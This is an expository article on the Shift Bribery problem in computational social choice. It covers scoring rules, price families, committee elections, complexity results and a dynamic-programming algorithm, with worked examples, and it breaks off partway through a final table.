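# Shift Bribery: computing the cheapest campaign for a single winner and for a committee seat

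## What the problem asks and the terms needed to discuss it

Shift Bribery is a problem in computational social choice, the field that uses computer science to study voting and other collective decisions. In an election where every voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, a campaigner wants a preferred candidate, p, to win. The campaigner can pay to move p higher in any voter's ranking, at a price that depends on the voter and on how far p moves. The other candidates keep their relative order. The question is whether a given budget is enough to make p win.

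Picture a club of five members that must choose a chair from four candidates, a, b, c and p. The manager of p's campaign has found out how the members rank them, best first:

- Voter 1: a, b, p, c
- Voter 2: a, b, c, p
- Voter 3: a, p, b, c
- Voter 4: c, b, p, a
- Voter 5: c, p, b, a

Moving p up one place in one member's ranking takes the manager an hour of conversation. How many hours the manager needs to make p win depends on how the club turns rankings into a winner. Under Plurality, each voter gives one point to their top candidate. Under t-Approval, each voter gives one point to each of their top t candidates, so Plurality is the case t = 1. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them, so with four candidates the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The candidate with the most points wins.

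| Candidate | Plurality | 2-Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| p | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Candidate b, for example, collects eight Borda points: two each from voters 1, 2 and 4, and one each from voters 3 and 5.

A tie for first place counts as success here. Under 2-Approval, the manager needs one hour. Moving p above b in voter 1's ranking raises p to three points, which ties with a. Under Borda, the manager needs two hours. One hour with voter 3 can move p above a, and one with voter 1 can move p above b, so that p and a tie on eight points. A single hour would leave p on seven points and a on eight or more.

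The club might instead elect a committee of k candidates. The simplest committee rules fill the seats with the k highest scorers. SNTV (single non-transferable vote) uses Plurality scores, Bloc uses k-Approval scores and k-Borda uses Borda scores. For two seats, SNTV picks a and c, while Bloc and k-Borda pick a and b. The campaign now succeeds if p belongs to at least one of the committees that tie for winning. Under k-Borda, an hour with voter 1 or voter 4 is enough, because p overtakes b, and p, b and c then tie on seven points for the second seat. An hour with any other voter is not enough, because b stays on eight, so the manager has to work out which rival p should overtake and in whose vote.

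### From buying whole votes to buying small changes

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006) began the study of such problems in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*. Their basic problem is to decide whether an outsider can make p win by rewriting the rankings of at most a fixed number of voters. In a variant, each voter has a price and the outsider has a budget. In both versions, a bribed voter votes exactly as the outsider dictates. They stressed that "bribery" implies no moral judgment of the voters: "Bribes are simply payments."

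A single price for any change to a voter's ballot is a crude assumption. In the club, the buyer could pay voter 2 to submit p, c, b, a, and p would win the Borda count outright with nine points. In this model, that reversal costs the same as swapping voter 2's second and third choices, although most people would agree to the swap far more readily.

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Swap Bribery* (2009), let the price grow with the size of the change. Listing a price for every possible ranking is impractical, since ten candidates allow 3,628,800 of them. They therefore priced the smallest possible change, a swap of two neighbouring candidates in one voter's ranking, and added up the prices of the swaps. Shift Bribery is the special case in which every swap must involve p. One practical reason they gave for singling it out is that people may regard it as unethical to spend campaign money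 on promoting somebody else's candidate.

In this special case, one price function per voter fully describes the costs by listing the cost of moving p up by one place, two places and so on. A unit shift moves p up one place in one ranking. A shift action lists how many places p climbs in each voter's ranking. The formal problem is to decide whether some shift action costs at most the budget B and makes p a winner or, in a committee election, a member of a winning committee.

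In the club, moving p from last to first in voter 2's ranking would also make p the Borda winner, but it would take three hours, while two short conversations with different members would be enough. A buyer who pays per ballot would prefer to change only voter 2's ballot. The two models can therefore lead to quite different campaigns for the same election.

### What people use it for

Elkind and colleagues had lawful campaigning in mind from the start. A campaign spends money to persuade groups of voters, and both the message and the cost vary from group to group. *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Committee Elections* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2016) extends the problem to committees and considers a wider range of cases, such as a parliamentary candidate who pays for meetings and leaflets, or a product manager who prepares a demonstration for the executives deciding which products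 the company will keep selling.

The cost of the cheapest campaign also measures how close a losing candidate came to winning. *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat, 2019) illustrates this with Formula 1. A season has about twenty races, and each race acts as a voter that ranks the drivers in finishing order. The price of moving a driver up to a given position in a race is the time gap between that driver and the one who finished there. The cheapest successful shift action is then the smallest total time the driver would have had to gain to become champion.

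Comparing candidates' scores is not always practical. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon (2017), in *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success*, point out that some rules give candidates no natural score, and that committee rules may score whole committees, of which there can be an enormous number. Their example uses approval ballots, on which voters mark the candidates they accept. Candidates a, b, c and p receive 7, 5, 4 and 1 approvals, and two seats are open. To get a seat, p needs four additional approvals, or only three if each one replaces an approval of a rival on the same ballot. A cost therefore means little unless we know which changes are allowed.

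Elections with the same scores can also differ in how much the rankings must change to produce a new winner. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, compare two Plurality elections in which a beats b by 50 votes to 49. In one, a's supporters all rank b second, so a single unit shift makes b the winner. In the other, they all rank b last, so with ten candidates b needs nine unit shifts in one ranking to win.

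Boehmer and colleagues also found that a measure based on the cheapest change does not reflect how many cheap changes exist. The 2007 Formula 1 champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. When they randomly swapped neighbouring finishers in that season's results, making about five swaps on average, the champion lost the title 22% of the time. That figure measures how easily random changes alter the outcome, while the cost of the cheapest campaign measures how little a well-informed opponent would need to spend to alter it.

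Election auditors work with a related quantity, the margin of victory. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) defines it as the smallest number of ballots an adversary must alter to elect someone else. It resembles the original bribery problem more than Shift Bribery because it counts altered ballots, regardless of how much each one changes, and any change of winner counts as success.

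The margin can be hard to see. Many Australian elections use instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to their next choice. In an example from Blom and colleagues, a starts with 55 votes, b with 41 and c with 40. The count eliminates c, 25 of c's ballots go to a, and a beats b by 80 to 41, an apparent margin of 20 ballots. But if one of b's supporters switches to c, the count eliminates b first, b's remaining ballots go to c, and c wins. The true margin is therefore one ballot. In the 2015 New South Wales election, the seat of Lismore had an apparent margin of 1,173 votes and a true margin of 209.

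If officials know that a faulty machine or an insecure channel affected fewer ballots than the margin, the result stands. As *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) explains, the margin also determines how many paper ballots to sample in a risk-limiting audit, which limits the chance that a wrong result goes unnoticed.

### What "hard" means

For the club, a computer could try every shift action. Voter 1 ranks p third, which leaves three options (moving p up zero, one or two places), and multiplying the options across all five members gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 shift actions. With a hundred voters who all rank p last among ten candidates, there are 10¹⁰⁰ shift actions, too many for any computer to try, so a useful algorithm has to avoid the full search.

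Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³, unlike 2ⁿ. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a solution that a computer can check quickly. For example, a Sudoku puzzle can take hours to fill in, but a finished grid can be checked in seconds. Under the scoring rules above, Shift Bribery is in NP, because a computer can quickly add up the price of a given shift action and recount the votes.

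A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answers. For example, Clique is the problem of deciding whether a network of people contains k who all know one another. We can look for k people who are all strangers by building a new network, in which two people are linked exactly when they don't know each other, and looking for a clique there. Any fast method for Clique therefore also finds groups of strangers quickly. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP itself. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers translate a known NP-hard problem into it. Translating the new problem into the known one would only show that the new problem is no harder.

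Whether P equals NP is an open question. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported in late November 2026 that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. Every NP-hardness result in this subject means that no fast algorithm solves all instances unless P = NP. A proof that the classes differ would remove that condition. A proof that they are equal would guarantee algorithms that are fast in theory but, as Basu and Sabin note, not necessarily in practice.

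One common way to handle an NP-hard problem is to accept an answer that may be somewhat worse than the best one. An algorithm has approximation ratio 2 if it always finds a successful campaign that costs at most twice as much as the cheapest one. If the cheapest campaign costs 1,000, the one it finds costs at most 2,000.

The other is to look for a small number in the input. Suppose a town wants to put cameras at k junctions so that every street has a camera at one end or the other. Any unwatched street needs a camera at one of its two ends, so an algorithm can try both and repeat this for the next unwatched street. After k cameras the search has split into at most 2ᵏ branches, however large the town is. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) multiplied by a polynomial in the input size, where f depends on k alone. With k = 10 and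 an input of size 1,000, a running time of 2ᵏ × n is about a million steps, while nᵏ is 10³⁰. However, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice*, warn that for many voting problems the known proofs give an f so large that the result does little more than classify the problem.

Some problems have no known algorithm of this kind. The standard example is Clique, with the size k of the group as the parameter. Another is Set Cover, such as deciding whether an employer can cover every required skill by hiring k applicants. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as Clique in this sense, and W[2]-hard if it is at least as hard as Set Cover. Proofs again use reductions, but a small parameter in the old problem must also give a small parameter in the new one. Researchers widely believe that no W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard problem is fixed-parameter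 tractable. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle it. Hardness also depends on the parameter, so the same problem can be fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of candidates and W[1]-hard when it is the number of voters.

### Who wants the problem to be hard

A campaign manager wants fast algorithms, but someone who worries about vote buying may want the problem to be hard, in the hope that a buyer who cannot compute a good plan will give up. This idea goes back to work by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick in 1989 on voters who misreport their preferences. The thesis *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) cites the NP-hardness of several restricted kinds of bribery as support for the view that bribery "may be infeasible in practice".

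NP-hardness is weak evidence that an election is safe from bribery, because it describes only the worst case. Every fast algorithm must fail on some elections, but those may not resemble real ones. For example, the best-known method for computing the exact margin of an instant-runoff election takes exponential time in the worst case, yet it found the margins of 25 real American elections in under two seconds each. Hardness of the exact problem also doesn't rule out quickly finding a plan that costs slightly more than the cheapest, which a vote buyer might accept. Elkind and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2009 and treated NP-hardness as a useful first step towards rules that actually resist dishonest behaviour. In practice a secret ballot probably protects an election better, since it hides both the rankings that the model assumes the buyer knows and whether a paid voter kept the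 bargain.

Bredereck and colleagues, in their 2016 study of committees, call Shift Bribery relatively easy for a single winner and find that it tends to be harder for committees, but there are exceptions in both directions. Borda is already NP-hard with one winner, and the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head victories, is hard to approximate even roughly. SNTV and Bloc stay easy for committees of any size. The contrast does hold in narrower cases. With the number of unit shifts needed as the parameter, finding the cheapest Borda campaign is fixed-parameter tractable for one winner and W[1]-hard for a committee. Some committee problems are hard to approximate although their single-winner versions are easy. For the Chamberlin–Courant rules, which try to give every voter a well-liked representative, even finding the winners without any campaigning is NP-hard.

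## How campaign costs are modelled

In the club election, every unit shift took one hour, but in general prices can differ between voters. An instance of Shift Bribery for a given voting rule consists of an election with n voters and m candidates, the preferred candidate p, a budget B, and a price function πᵢ for each voter i, where πᵢ(ℓ) is the cost of moving p up by ℓ places in that voter's ranking.

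Every price function starts at πᵢ(0) = 0 and never decreases, so moving p further up a vote never costs less. Since p can move up at most m − 1 positions, at most m − 1 numbers describe one voter's prices. With a thousand voters and ten candidates, there are at most 9,000 prices in total.

The cost of a shift action s = (s₁, …, sₙ) is the sum over all voters:

π₁(s₁) + π₂(s₂) + … + πₙ(sₙ)

The question is whether a shift action costing at most B can make p win or tie. In the optimisation version, there is no budget, and the goal is to find the cheapest successful action. A fast method for the yes-or-no question can also find the lowest cost through binary search over possible budgets.

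*Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* (Elkind and Faliszewski, 2010) likens swapping two adjacent candidates in a voter's ranking to running an advertisement that compares them. In Shift Bribery, one of the two must be the campaign's own candidate, p. Some voters will not move p above a favourite for any money, and the model can represent them by setting the price of that shift above the budget.

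### Families of prices

The problem's difficulty depends partly on the shape of the price functions. *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compares five families of these functions.

| Family | Condition | Example: price of 1, 2 and 3 places | A campaign it could describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Every unit shift costs 1 for every voter | 1, 2, 3 | A volunteer needs an hour of talk for each place |
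| Convex | Each further place costs at least as much as the one before | 1, 3, 7 | Voters readily move p past candidates they barely know, but defend their favourites |
| All-or-nothing | The voter charges one fixed sum however far p moves | 4, 4, 4 | The journey to a remote farm is the whole expense |
| Sortable | Of two voters with the same ranking, one who charges more for ℓ places also charges more for ℓ + 1 | 2, 4, 6 for one voter and 3, 6, 9 for the other | The same leaflets work on everyone, but some people need more of them |
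| Arbitrary | The price never falls | 5, 5, 20 | One meeting gains two places, and the third requires an expensive promise |

Unit prices are both convex and sortable. Convex prices need not be sortable. For example, of two voters with the same ranking, one might charge 1 for one place and 10 for two, while the other charges 2 and 4. Both price lists are convex, but the first voter is cheaper for one place and more expensive for two. All-or-nothing prices are always sortable, but they are not convex when p can climb at least two places, because the first place costs the full fee and the second adds nothing.

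These distinctions affect how a campaigner can search for the cheapest campaign. With sortable prices, the campaigner can order voters who share a ranking from cheapest to most expensive, and only has to decide how many of them to pay for each distance. For Borda, Bredereck and colleagues list the problem as fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates when prices are unit, sortable or all-or-nothing. For convex and arbitrary prices, they list only algorithms whose running time is polynomial with a degree that grows with the number of candidates.

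Convex prices also make it easy to find the cheapest way to buy a fixed number of unit shifts when it doesn't matter which votes they come from. The campaign repeatedly buys the cheapest available shift until it has enough. This method can fail with flat fees. Suppose a campaign needs three shifts. One voter ranks p last of four candidates and charges 4 to move p up any number of places, while three others rank p second and charge 2 each. Buying the cheapest shift each time costs 6, but the first voter alone can supply all three for 4.

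### One election, three campaigns

Three voters rank four candidates, best first:

- Voter 1: a, b, p, c
- Voter 2: b, a, c, p
- Voter 3: a, p, b, c

The Borda scores are 8 for a, 6 for b, 3 for p and 1 for c. Each unit shift gives p a point and takes one from the candidate p passes.

Suppose first that the campaigner faces unit prices. Two unit shifts would bring p to 5 points, but they cannot take the necessary three points from a. Three unit shifts bring p to 6. Candidate b is then no obstacle, but a must lose two points, so p has to pass a in two rankings. Passing a takes one shift in voter 3's ranking and two in either of the others. The cheapest win therefore costs 3 and moves p up one place in voter 3's ranking and two places in voter 1's or voter 2's. The four other ways to make three unit shifts all leave a ahead with seven points.

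Now suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 charge all-or-nothing prices of 4, 2 and 3. The campaigner may as well move p to the top of each paid voter's ranking. Paying one voter is never enough, because a keeps seven points and p reaches at most six. Paying voters 2 and 3 costs 5 and gives p seven points, against six for a and five for b. The other two pairs cost 6 and 7, so 5 is the lowest cost.

If prices are again one unit per shift but the voters elect a committee of two by k-Borda, moving p up one place in the rankings of voters 1 and 3 is enough. Candidate a drops to seven points, and p and b tie on five for the second seat. Moving p up only one place in one ranking would leave p on four and b on at least five, so the seat costs 2.

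Under k-Borda a seat never costs more than outright victory, because a candidate with the highest Borda score always belongs to a winning committee. The cheapest plan for a seat can still be harder to compute. To come first, p must catch every rival, so for a given number of unit shifts the campaigner knows how many points each rival has to lose. For a committee of k, up to k − 1 rivals may stay ahead of p, and the campaigner has to decide which ones. In the example, it is easy to see that the campaigner should leave a alone and catch b. Using the two unit shifts on voters 2 and 3 would fail, because p would pass c and a in those rankings and b would keep its six points. With thirty candidates and ten seats, there are 10,015,005 ways to choose the nine rivals who stay ahead.

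### Swap Bribery and the value of moving only p

In Swap Bribery, the broader problem that Shift Bribery comes from, the campaigner may also pay voters to reorder the other candidates. Each voter has a price for every ordered pair of candidates (x, y), which the campaigner pays to swap the two when x is directly above y.

The hard part of planning a campaign is choosing a target ranking for each voter. Once a target is chosen, the cheapest way to reach it is easy to find. Elkind and colleagues showed that each pair of candidates whose order differs between the old and new rankings must swap once, and no other pair needs to swap. The cost of turning a, b, c into c, b, a is therefore the total price of three swaps (a with b, a with c, and b with c).

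A Shift Bribery instance can be expressed as a Swap Bribery instance by choosing suitable swap prices for each voter. Let c₁, c₂, … be the candidates above p in the voter's ranking, counting upward from p. Moving p past c₁ costs π(1), and moving p past each later candidate c_ℓ costs π(ℓ) − π(ℓ − 1). Every other swap costs more than the budget, so the rivals cannot change places with one another and p has to pass them in order. Moving p up ℓ places therefore costs exactly π(ℓ). For example, a voter who charges 5, 5 and 20 for one, two and three places gets swap prices of 5, 0 and 15.

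Allowing the other swaps makes the problem much harder. Under t-Approval, Shift Bribery can be solved in polynomial time for every t. Swap Bribery can also be solved in polynomial time for Plurality and for Veto, where each voter votes against a single candidate, but it is NP-complete for t-Approval with any fixed t of 2 or more.

For t = 3, Elkind and colleagues reduce from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding whether, given 3K people and a list of possible teams of three, some K of the teams contain everybody exactly once. Each person becomes a candidate, and each team becomes a voter who approves its three members. Extra voters bring each of these candidates to one point more than p. The budget is K, and moving p up costs more than that, so the campaigner can only pull the others down. For a price of 1, a team's voter will replace all three members with candidates who have hardly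 any points. The campaigner must take a point from each of the 3K candidates by paying K voters, who can remove three points each, and this is possible exactly when K teams contain everybody once. None of the swaps involves p, so no such campaign exists in Shift Bribery. Larger values of t need only some extra candidates who always occupy approved places.

The case t = 2 follows from Possible Winner, the problem of deciding whether partly known rankings can be completed so that p wins. To translate it, let swapping two candidates cost 1 if the known part of the ranking fixes their order, and 0 otherwise. Then p can win on a budget of zero exactly when some completion makes p win. This also rules out approximation wherever Possible Winner is hard, because an algorithm with any approximation ratio must find a free campaign when one exists, and would therefore solve Possible Winner. Elkind and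 colleagues found no similar translation into Shift Bribery.

When t is part of the input, Swap Bribery for t-Approval is NP-complete even with a single voter. It can be cheaper to reorder a candidate's rivals before moving the candidate up. Suppose t is 2 and a voter ranks u first, w second and p third, so p needs to reach second place. Moving p past w costs 10. If swapping u with w costs 1 and moving p past u is free, the campaigner can make those two swaps instead and pay only 1. With many rivals above p, the campaigner has to work out which of them to rearrange, and this search can encode a hard problem about networks.

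Dorn and Schlotter (2010), in *Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Swap Bribery*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for t-Approval when every swap costs 1. They also proved that for every fixed t ≥ 2 the problem becomes NP-complete if some swaps cost 1 and others 1 + ε, for any ε > 0. Such small differences matter little to a campaigner who can accept a near-optimal plan. If all prices lie between 1 and 1.1, treating them all as 1 gives a campaign that costs at most 10% more than the cheapest.

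### Testing the assumptions

In the model, the campaigner knows every voter's full ranking. Bredereck and colleagues suggest pre-election polls as a source, and note that the rankings are sometimes public, as for a racing driver who studies last season's results. The assumption suits Formula 1 better than a national election, where pollsters reach a small share of voters and often ask only for their first choice. Small mistakes can ruin a plan. In the three-voter Borda election, suppose voter 3 really ranks b above p. The plan that moves p up two places with voter 1 and one place with voter 3 then leaves candidate a two points ahead. The campaigner also has to know the prices, and voters who expect payment have a reason to exaggerate them.

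Adding up separate prices is also a simplification, because it ignores bulk discounts and broadcasts that change many rankings at once. Elkind and Faliszewski partly address this with weighted voters, treating a group of people who share a ranking and respond to the same promotion as one voter whose ballot counts many times. In their example, an advertiser wants more clicks than its competitors on a search engine. The ads are the candidates, the search terms are the voters, weighted by popularity, and the points for each position are its click rate. Weights make the exact problem NP-complete even for Plurality, because the campaigner must combine groups of different sizes and prices to reach a target. *Coalition Tactics* (2026), which concerns parliamentary elections, keeps the basic form of the cost. It lets a campaign raise any party of a coalition, but each voter's charge still depends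 only on how many pairs of parties change order.

The model also assumes that voters do not influence one another. *Shift Bribery over Social Networks* (Hota, Bandopadhyay and Dey, 2025) places them in a network. If a campaign pays voter j to move p up by sⱼ places, and the link from j to i has strength w, then i moves p up by about w × sⱼ places for free. With this influence, the problem is NP-complete even with two candidates and unit prices. Without a network, that case is trivial, because the campaigner can buy votes until p has a majority.

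The proof uses n people in a network and n − 1 people with no links, all of whom prefer p's rival. To win, p needs n of the 2n − 1 votes. Each payment inside the network wins one person and all of that person's neighbours. So k payments are enough exactly when some k people in the network are together linked to everyone else in it. Deciding whether such a group exists is the NP-complete problem Dominating Set. The hardness depends on the shape of the network. Hota and colleagues again have a fast algorithm for Plurality when everyone influences everyone else equally and each voter's price is proportional to the distance p moves.

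Paying a voter does not guarantee their vote either. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Election with Bribed Voter Uncertainty*, study a Plurality election in which each voter has a fixed price and a known probability of voting as agreed. Otherwise the voter stays at home or the authorities discard the ballot, so the vote counts for nobody. The campaigner wants the highest chance of winning within the budget. A failed bribe still helps, because it takes a vote from a rival. If the leader has 60 votes and p has 50, paying eight of the leader's supporters cuts the lead to two, and p wins if at least three of the eight vote for p.

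When every bribe works, a simple greedy algorithm solves the problem. With uncertainty, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible winning probability unless P = NP, even with two candidates. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the proof relies on elections where the best chance of winning is so small that a campaign would gain nothing useful from making it ten times larger. For a fixed number of candidates, Chen and colleagues also have an algorithm that comes within any chosen ε of the best probability and is fixed-parameter tractable in the gap between p and the leader. The algorithm is purely theoretical, since with two candidates and ε = 0.1, the bound on its running time includes the number of voters raised to a power in the millions.

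The model also omits rival campaigns, which matter because a cheapest plan usually wins by the narrowest possible margin. In the three-voter election, the plans that cost 3 produce a tie, and a rival can undo either with one swap. To withstand one such swap, p needs five unit shifts: two places with voter 1, two with voter 2 and one with voter 3. Then p leads both a and b by eight points to five, and one swap can only reduce the lead to seven against six. Four shifts are not enough, because p reaches seven points, a keeps at least six, and one swap puts a ahead.

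In *Multi-Party Campaigning*, Koutecký and Talmon (2020) let several campaigns take turns over a fixed number of rounds, each with a limited number of swaps per turn. They assume the worst case, in which all the rivals care only about stopping p, so four rivals can be treated as one opponent with four times as many swaps. The campaign for p has a winning strategy if it has a first move such that, for every reply, it has a second move, and so on until p wins. Koutecký and Talmon write this condition as a logical formula about whole numbers and show that finding a winning strategy is fixed-parameter tractable when the number of rounds and the number of different rankings are both small. Each extra round can exponentially increase the time needed to process the formula, so the method suits short contests with few different rankings.

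The approach also covers voters who react to earlier offers. A loyal voter accepts one payment and refuses all later ones, a semi-loyal voter charges more each time, and a greedy voter sides with the highest bidder. Budgets can change during the campaign, for example when donors give more to a candidate who rises in the polls.

### Campaigns that cannot backfire

A campaign that only partly succeeds can leave the campaigner worse off than no campaign. *How Hard is Safe Bribery?* (Karia, Mallick and Dey, 2022) gives an example under Plurality voting. Candidate a has ten votes, b has eight and c has four. The campaigner likes c best, then a, then b, and pays six of a's supporters to vote for c. If all six comply, c wins with ten votes. If only three do, a and c have seven votes each and b, the campaigner's least preferred candidate, wins with eight.

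A campaign is safe if p wins when every paid voter complies, and if the winner is never worse for the campaigner than the original winner, no matter which voters comply or how fully. In Shift Bribery, a voter complies partially by moving p up fewer places than agreed. Both three-unit plans in the three-voter Borda election are safe, because if any voter falls short, a wins as before and the campaigner loses only the money spent.

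A safe campaign may therefore have almost no chance of electing p, and an otherwise excellent campaign is unsafe if even one unlikely pattern of compliance would do harm. A campaigner who can estimate how reliable each voter is would probably do better to weigh the probabilities, as in the model of Chen and colleagues.

Finding a safe campaign is at least as hard as finding an ordinary one, because when the campaigner ranks the original winner last, no outcome can be worse, so every successful campaign is safe and the two problems are the same. Safe Shift Bribery is therefore NP-hard for Borda, for Copeland, and for Maximin, which scores each candidate by their votes in their worst head-to-head contest. For these three rules, even checking whether a given campaign is safe has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP. Checking an ordinary campaign takes only a recount, but a safety check has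 to cover every combination of voters who might fall short. When the number of candidates is fixed, Karia and colleagues can check and find safe campaigns in polynomial time under any rule that treats all voters alike and makes the winner easy to compute.

Both tasks are easy for Plurality and t-Approval with any number of candidates, if the campaign only moves p. If the campaigner instead pays voters to cast entirely new ballots, even checking safety under t-Approval is hard.

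## Plurality and approval scoring, where the cheapest campaign is easy to find

Under t-Approval, only a voter's top t candidates score, so a campaigner gains nothing by bribing a voter who already ranks p among them. With any other voter, moving p up without reaching position t changes no score, and moving p past position t can only add to the cost. The only sensible purchase from such a voter therefore moves p exactly to position t, as Elkind and colleagues observed when they proved in 2009 that Shift Bribery is easy for t-Approval.

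This purchase always gives p one point and takes one from the rival at position t, who drops to position t + 1. The other rivals that p passes also drop a place, but they were already below position t and had no point to lose. In the club election, the hour with voter 1 (a, b, p, c) that makes p a winner under 2-Approval also takes a point from b. A second hour would move p above a, but a would still be second and keep its point, so the manager cannot take a point from a through this voter.

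Under Plurality, the rival who loses the point is the voter's original favourite. Under Veto (t-Approval with t = m − 1), the campaigner only needs to bribe voters who rank p last, and each bribe moves the candidate just above p into last place.

The campaigner therefore needs only one number from each price function, the cost of reaching position t, so it makes no difference whether the prices are convex, flat or irregular. The campaigner can also sort the available voters into groups that don't overlap, one for each rival, made up of the voters who rank that rival at position t and p somewhere below. Buying a vote from a group takes a point only from that group's rival. Under Borda, a single purchase can take points from many rivals at once, and the problem is NP-hard.

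Some groups may be empty. If every voter ranks a first, a can never lose a point under 2-Approval, so p can tie with a only if every voter approves p.

### The cheapest way to elect one winner

Buying the cheapest votes until p wins can waste money on the supporters of weak rivals. Suppose that in a Plurality election a has six supporters who charge 3 each, c has three who charge 2 each, and p has none. Buying the cheapest votes first means buying all three of c's supporters and then two of a's, which costs 12. Buying three of a's supporters costs only 9 and leaves all three candidates tied on three points.

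The remedy is to fix p's final score in advance. The campaigner doesn't know which final score is best, but there are at most n + 1 possibilities, so a computer can try them all. For each target score q, it does the following:

1. For every rival with more than q points, buy the cheapest votes in that rival's group until the rival is down to q. If the group is too small, give up on this target.
2. If p still has fewer than q points, buy the cheapest remaining votes from any group until p reaches q.
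3. Record the total cost.

The answer is the cheapest plan over all targets. For a given target, every campaign must make the purchases in step 1, because a rival loses points only when votes are bought from its own group. Replacing the votes bought from a group with the same number of its cheapest votes never raises the cost. After that, each remaining vote gives p one point, so the cheapest ones are the best choice. If step 1 lifts p above q, the plan still works, since no rival has more than q.

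Suppose a Plurality election has ten voters. Four rank candidate a first, six rank b first, and all ten rank p second. To move p to the top, a's supporters charge 5, 100, 100 and 100, and b's supporters charge 2, 2, 2, 100, 100 and 100.

| Target score | Votes that bring rivals down | Further votes for p | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two from a, four from b: 211 | None | 211 |
| 3 | One from a, three from b: 11 | None | 11 |
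| 4 | Two from b: 4 | One from b, one from a: 7 | 11 |
| 5 | One from b: 2 | Two from b, one from a, one at 100: 109 | 111 |
| 6 | None | Three from b, one from a, two at 100: 211 | 211 |

The cheapest campaign costs 11, and targets 3 and 4 both lead to it. It buys one of a's supporters and three of b's, so p wins with four points to three each for a and b. Lower and higher targets cost more.

After sorting the votes by price once, the algorithm takes roughly n + m steps for each target, or n × (n + m) steps in all. With a thousand voters and ten candidates, that is about a million steps.

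The second step relies on every vote being worth one point, which is why the method fails for weighted voters.

### Committees, and which rivals to leave alone

SNTV fills its k seats by Plurality score and Bloc by k-Approval score, so a purchase gives p one point and takes one from a rival, as before. But p can now win a seat even if up to k − 1 rivals keep higher scores.

In the club election, a has three first places, c has two, and b and p have none. To make p the chair under Plurality, the manager needs two hours, one with voter 3 and one with voter 5, which leaves a and p tied on two points. For one of two seats under SNTV, an hour with voter 5 is enough, because it moves a point from c to p and they tie for the second seat on one point each. An hour with voter 3 would fail, because it takes a point from a, whom p doesn't need to catch, and leaves c on two.

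Bredereck and colleagues stated in 2016 that Shift Bribery for SNTV and Bloc has a polynomial-time algorithm for any prices. The algorithm they outline again tries every final score for p, then looks for the cheapest way to bring down all but k − 1 of the rivals above that score. The open question is how to choose the k − 1 exceptions, because there can be too many possible sets to try them all.

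In a 2018 preprint with the full proof, Bredereck and colleagues use a shortcut that does not always find the cheapest campaign. For each rival above the target score, they calculate the cost of bringing that rival down to it. They leave alone the k − 1 rivals who cost the most, bring down the others, and buy the cheapest further votes if p still needs points.

The ten-voter election shows why, if the voters now elect a committee of two by SNTV. With a target of three points, bringing a down from four points takes one vote and costs 5, while bringing b down from six takes three votes and costs 6. The shortcut leaves b alone and brings a down. But p then has only one point and must buy two more votes at 2 each, for a total of 9. No other target gives the shortcut a lower cost. The total is 105 for a target of two points and 11 for a target of four.

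Bringing b down instead costs 6 in total, because the three votes taken from b also give p the three points it needs. Then a has four points and b and p have three each, so p ties for the second seat. The shortcut fails because it compares only the cost of bringing each rival down and ignores how many points p gains in the process. With a budget of 6, 7 or 8, it would wrongly report that p cannot get a seat.

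The shortcut's campaign never costs more than twice as much as the cheapest one. Suppose the cheapest campaign costs X and leaves p with q points. When the shortcut tries the target q, bringing rivals down costs at most X, because the cheapest campaign brings down at least as many rivals and the shortcut picks the least expensive ones. The further votes also cost at most X. If p needs d votes in total, the d cheapest votes in the election together cost no more than X, and enough of them are still available to make up the difference after the shortcut has bought its first votes.

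### A dynamic program that finds the cheapest seat

The theorem itself is correct and can be proved with a dynamic program, which builds the answer to a large problem from a table of answers to smaller ones. The program goes through the rivals one at a time, tracking how many of those processed so far stay above p and how many votes have been bought.

Fix a target score q. Since every purchase gives p exactly one point, the campaign must buy exactly q minus p's current score votes. Let C(i, j) be the cost of the j cheapest votes in the group of rival i, or infinity if the group has fewer than j members. Let F(i, u, v) be the lowest cost of buying v votes from the groups of the first i rivals so that exactly u of these rivals end up with more than q points. Before the program considers any rival, F(0, 0, 0) = 0, and every other F(0, u, v) is infinite. Each new rival then adds one step:

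F(i, u, v) = the minimum over j of F(i − 1, u − e, v − j) + C(i, j)

Here j is the number of votes bought from rival i's group, and e is 1 if rival i still has more than q points after losing j points, and 0 otherwise. After processing every rival, the program takes the lowest cost among the entries with the required number of votes and at most k − 1 rivals above p. It repeats this for every target and keeps the cheapest campaign.

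For the ten-voter election with two seats and a target of three points, the campaign must buy three votes. The program compares four ways of dividing them:

| Votes from a's group | Votes from b's group | Final scores of a, b and p | Rivals above p | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 1 | 6 |
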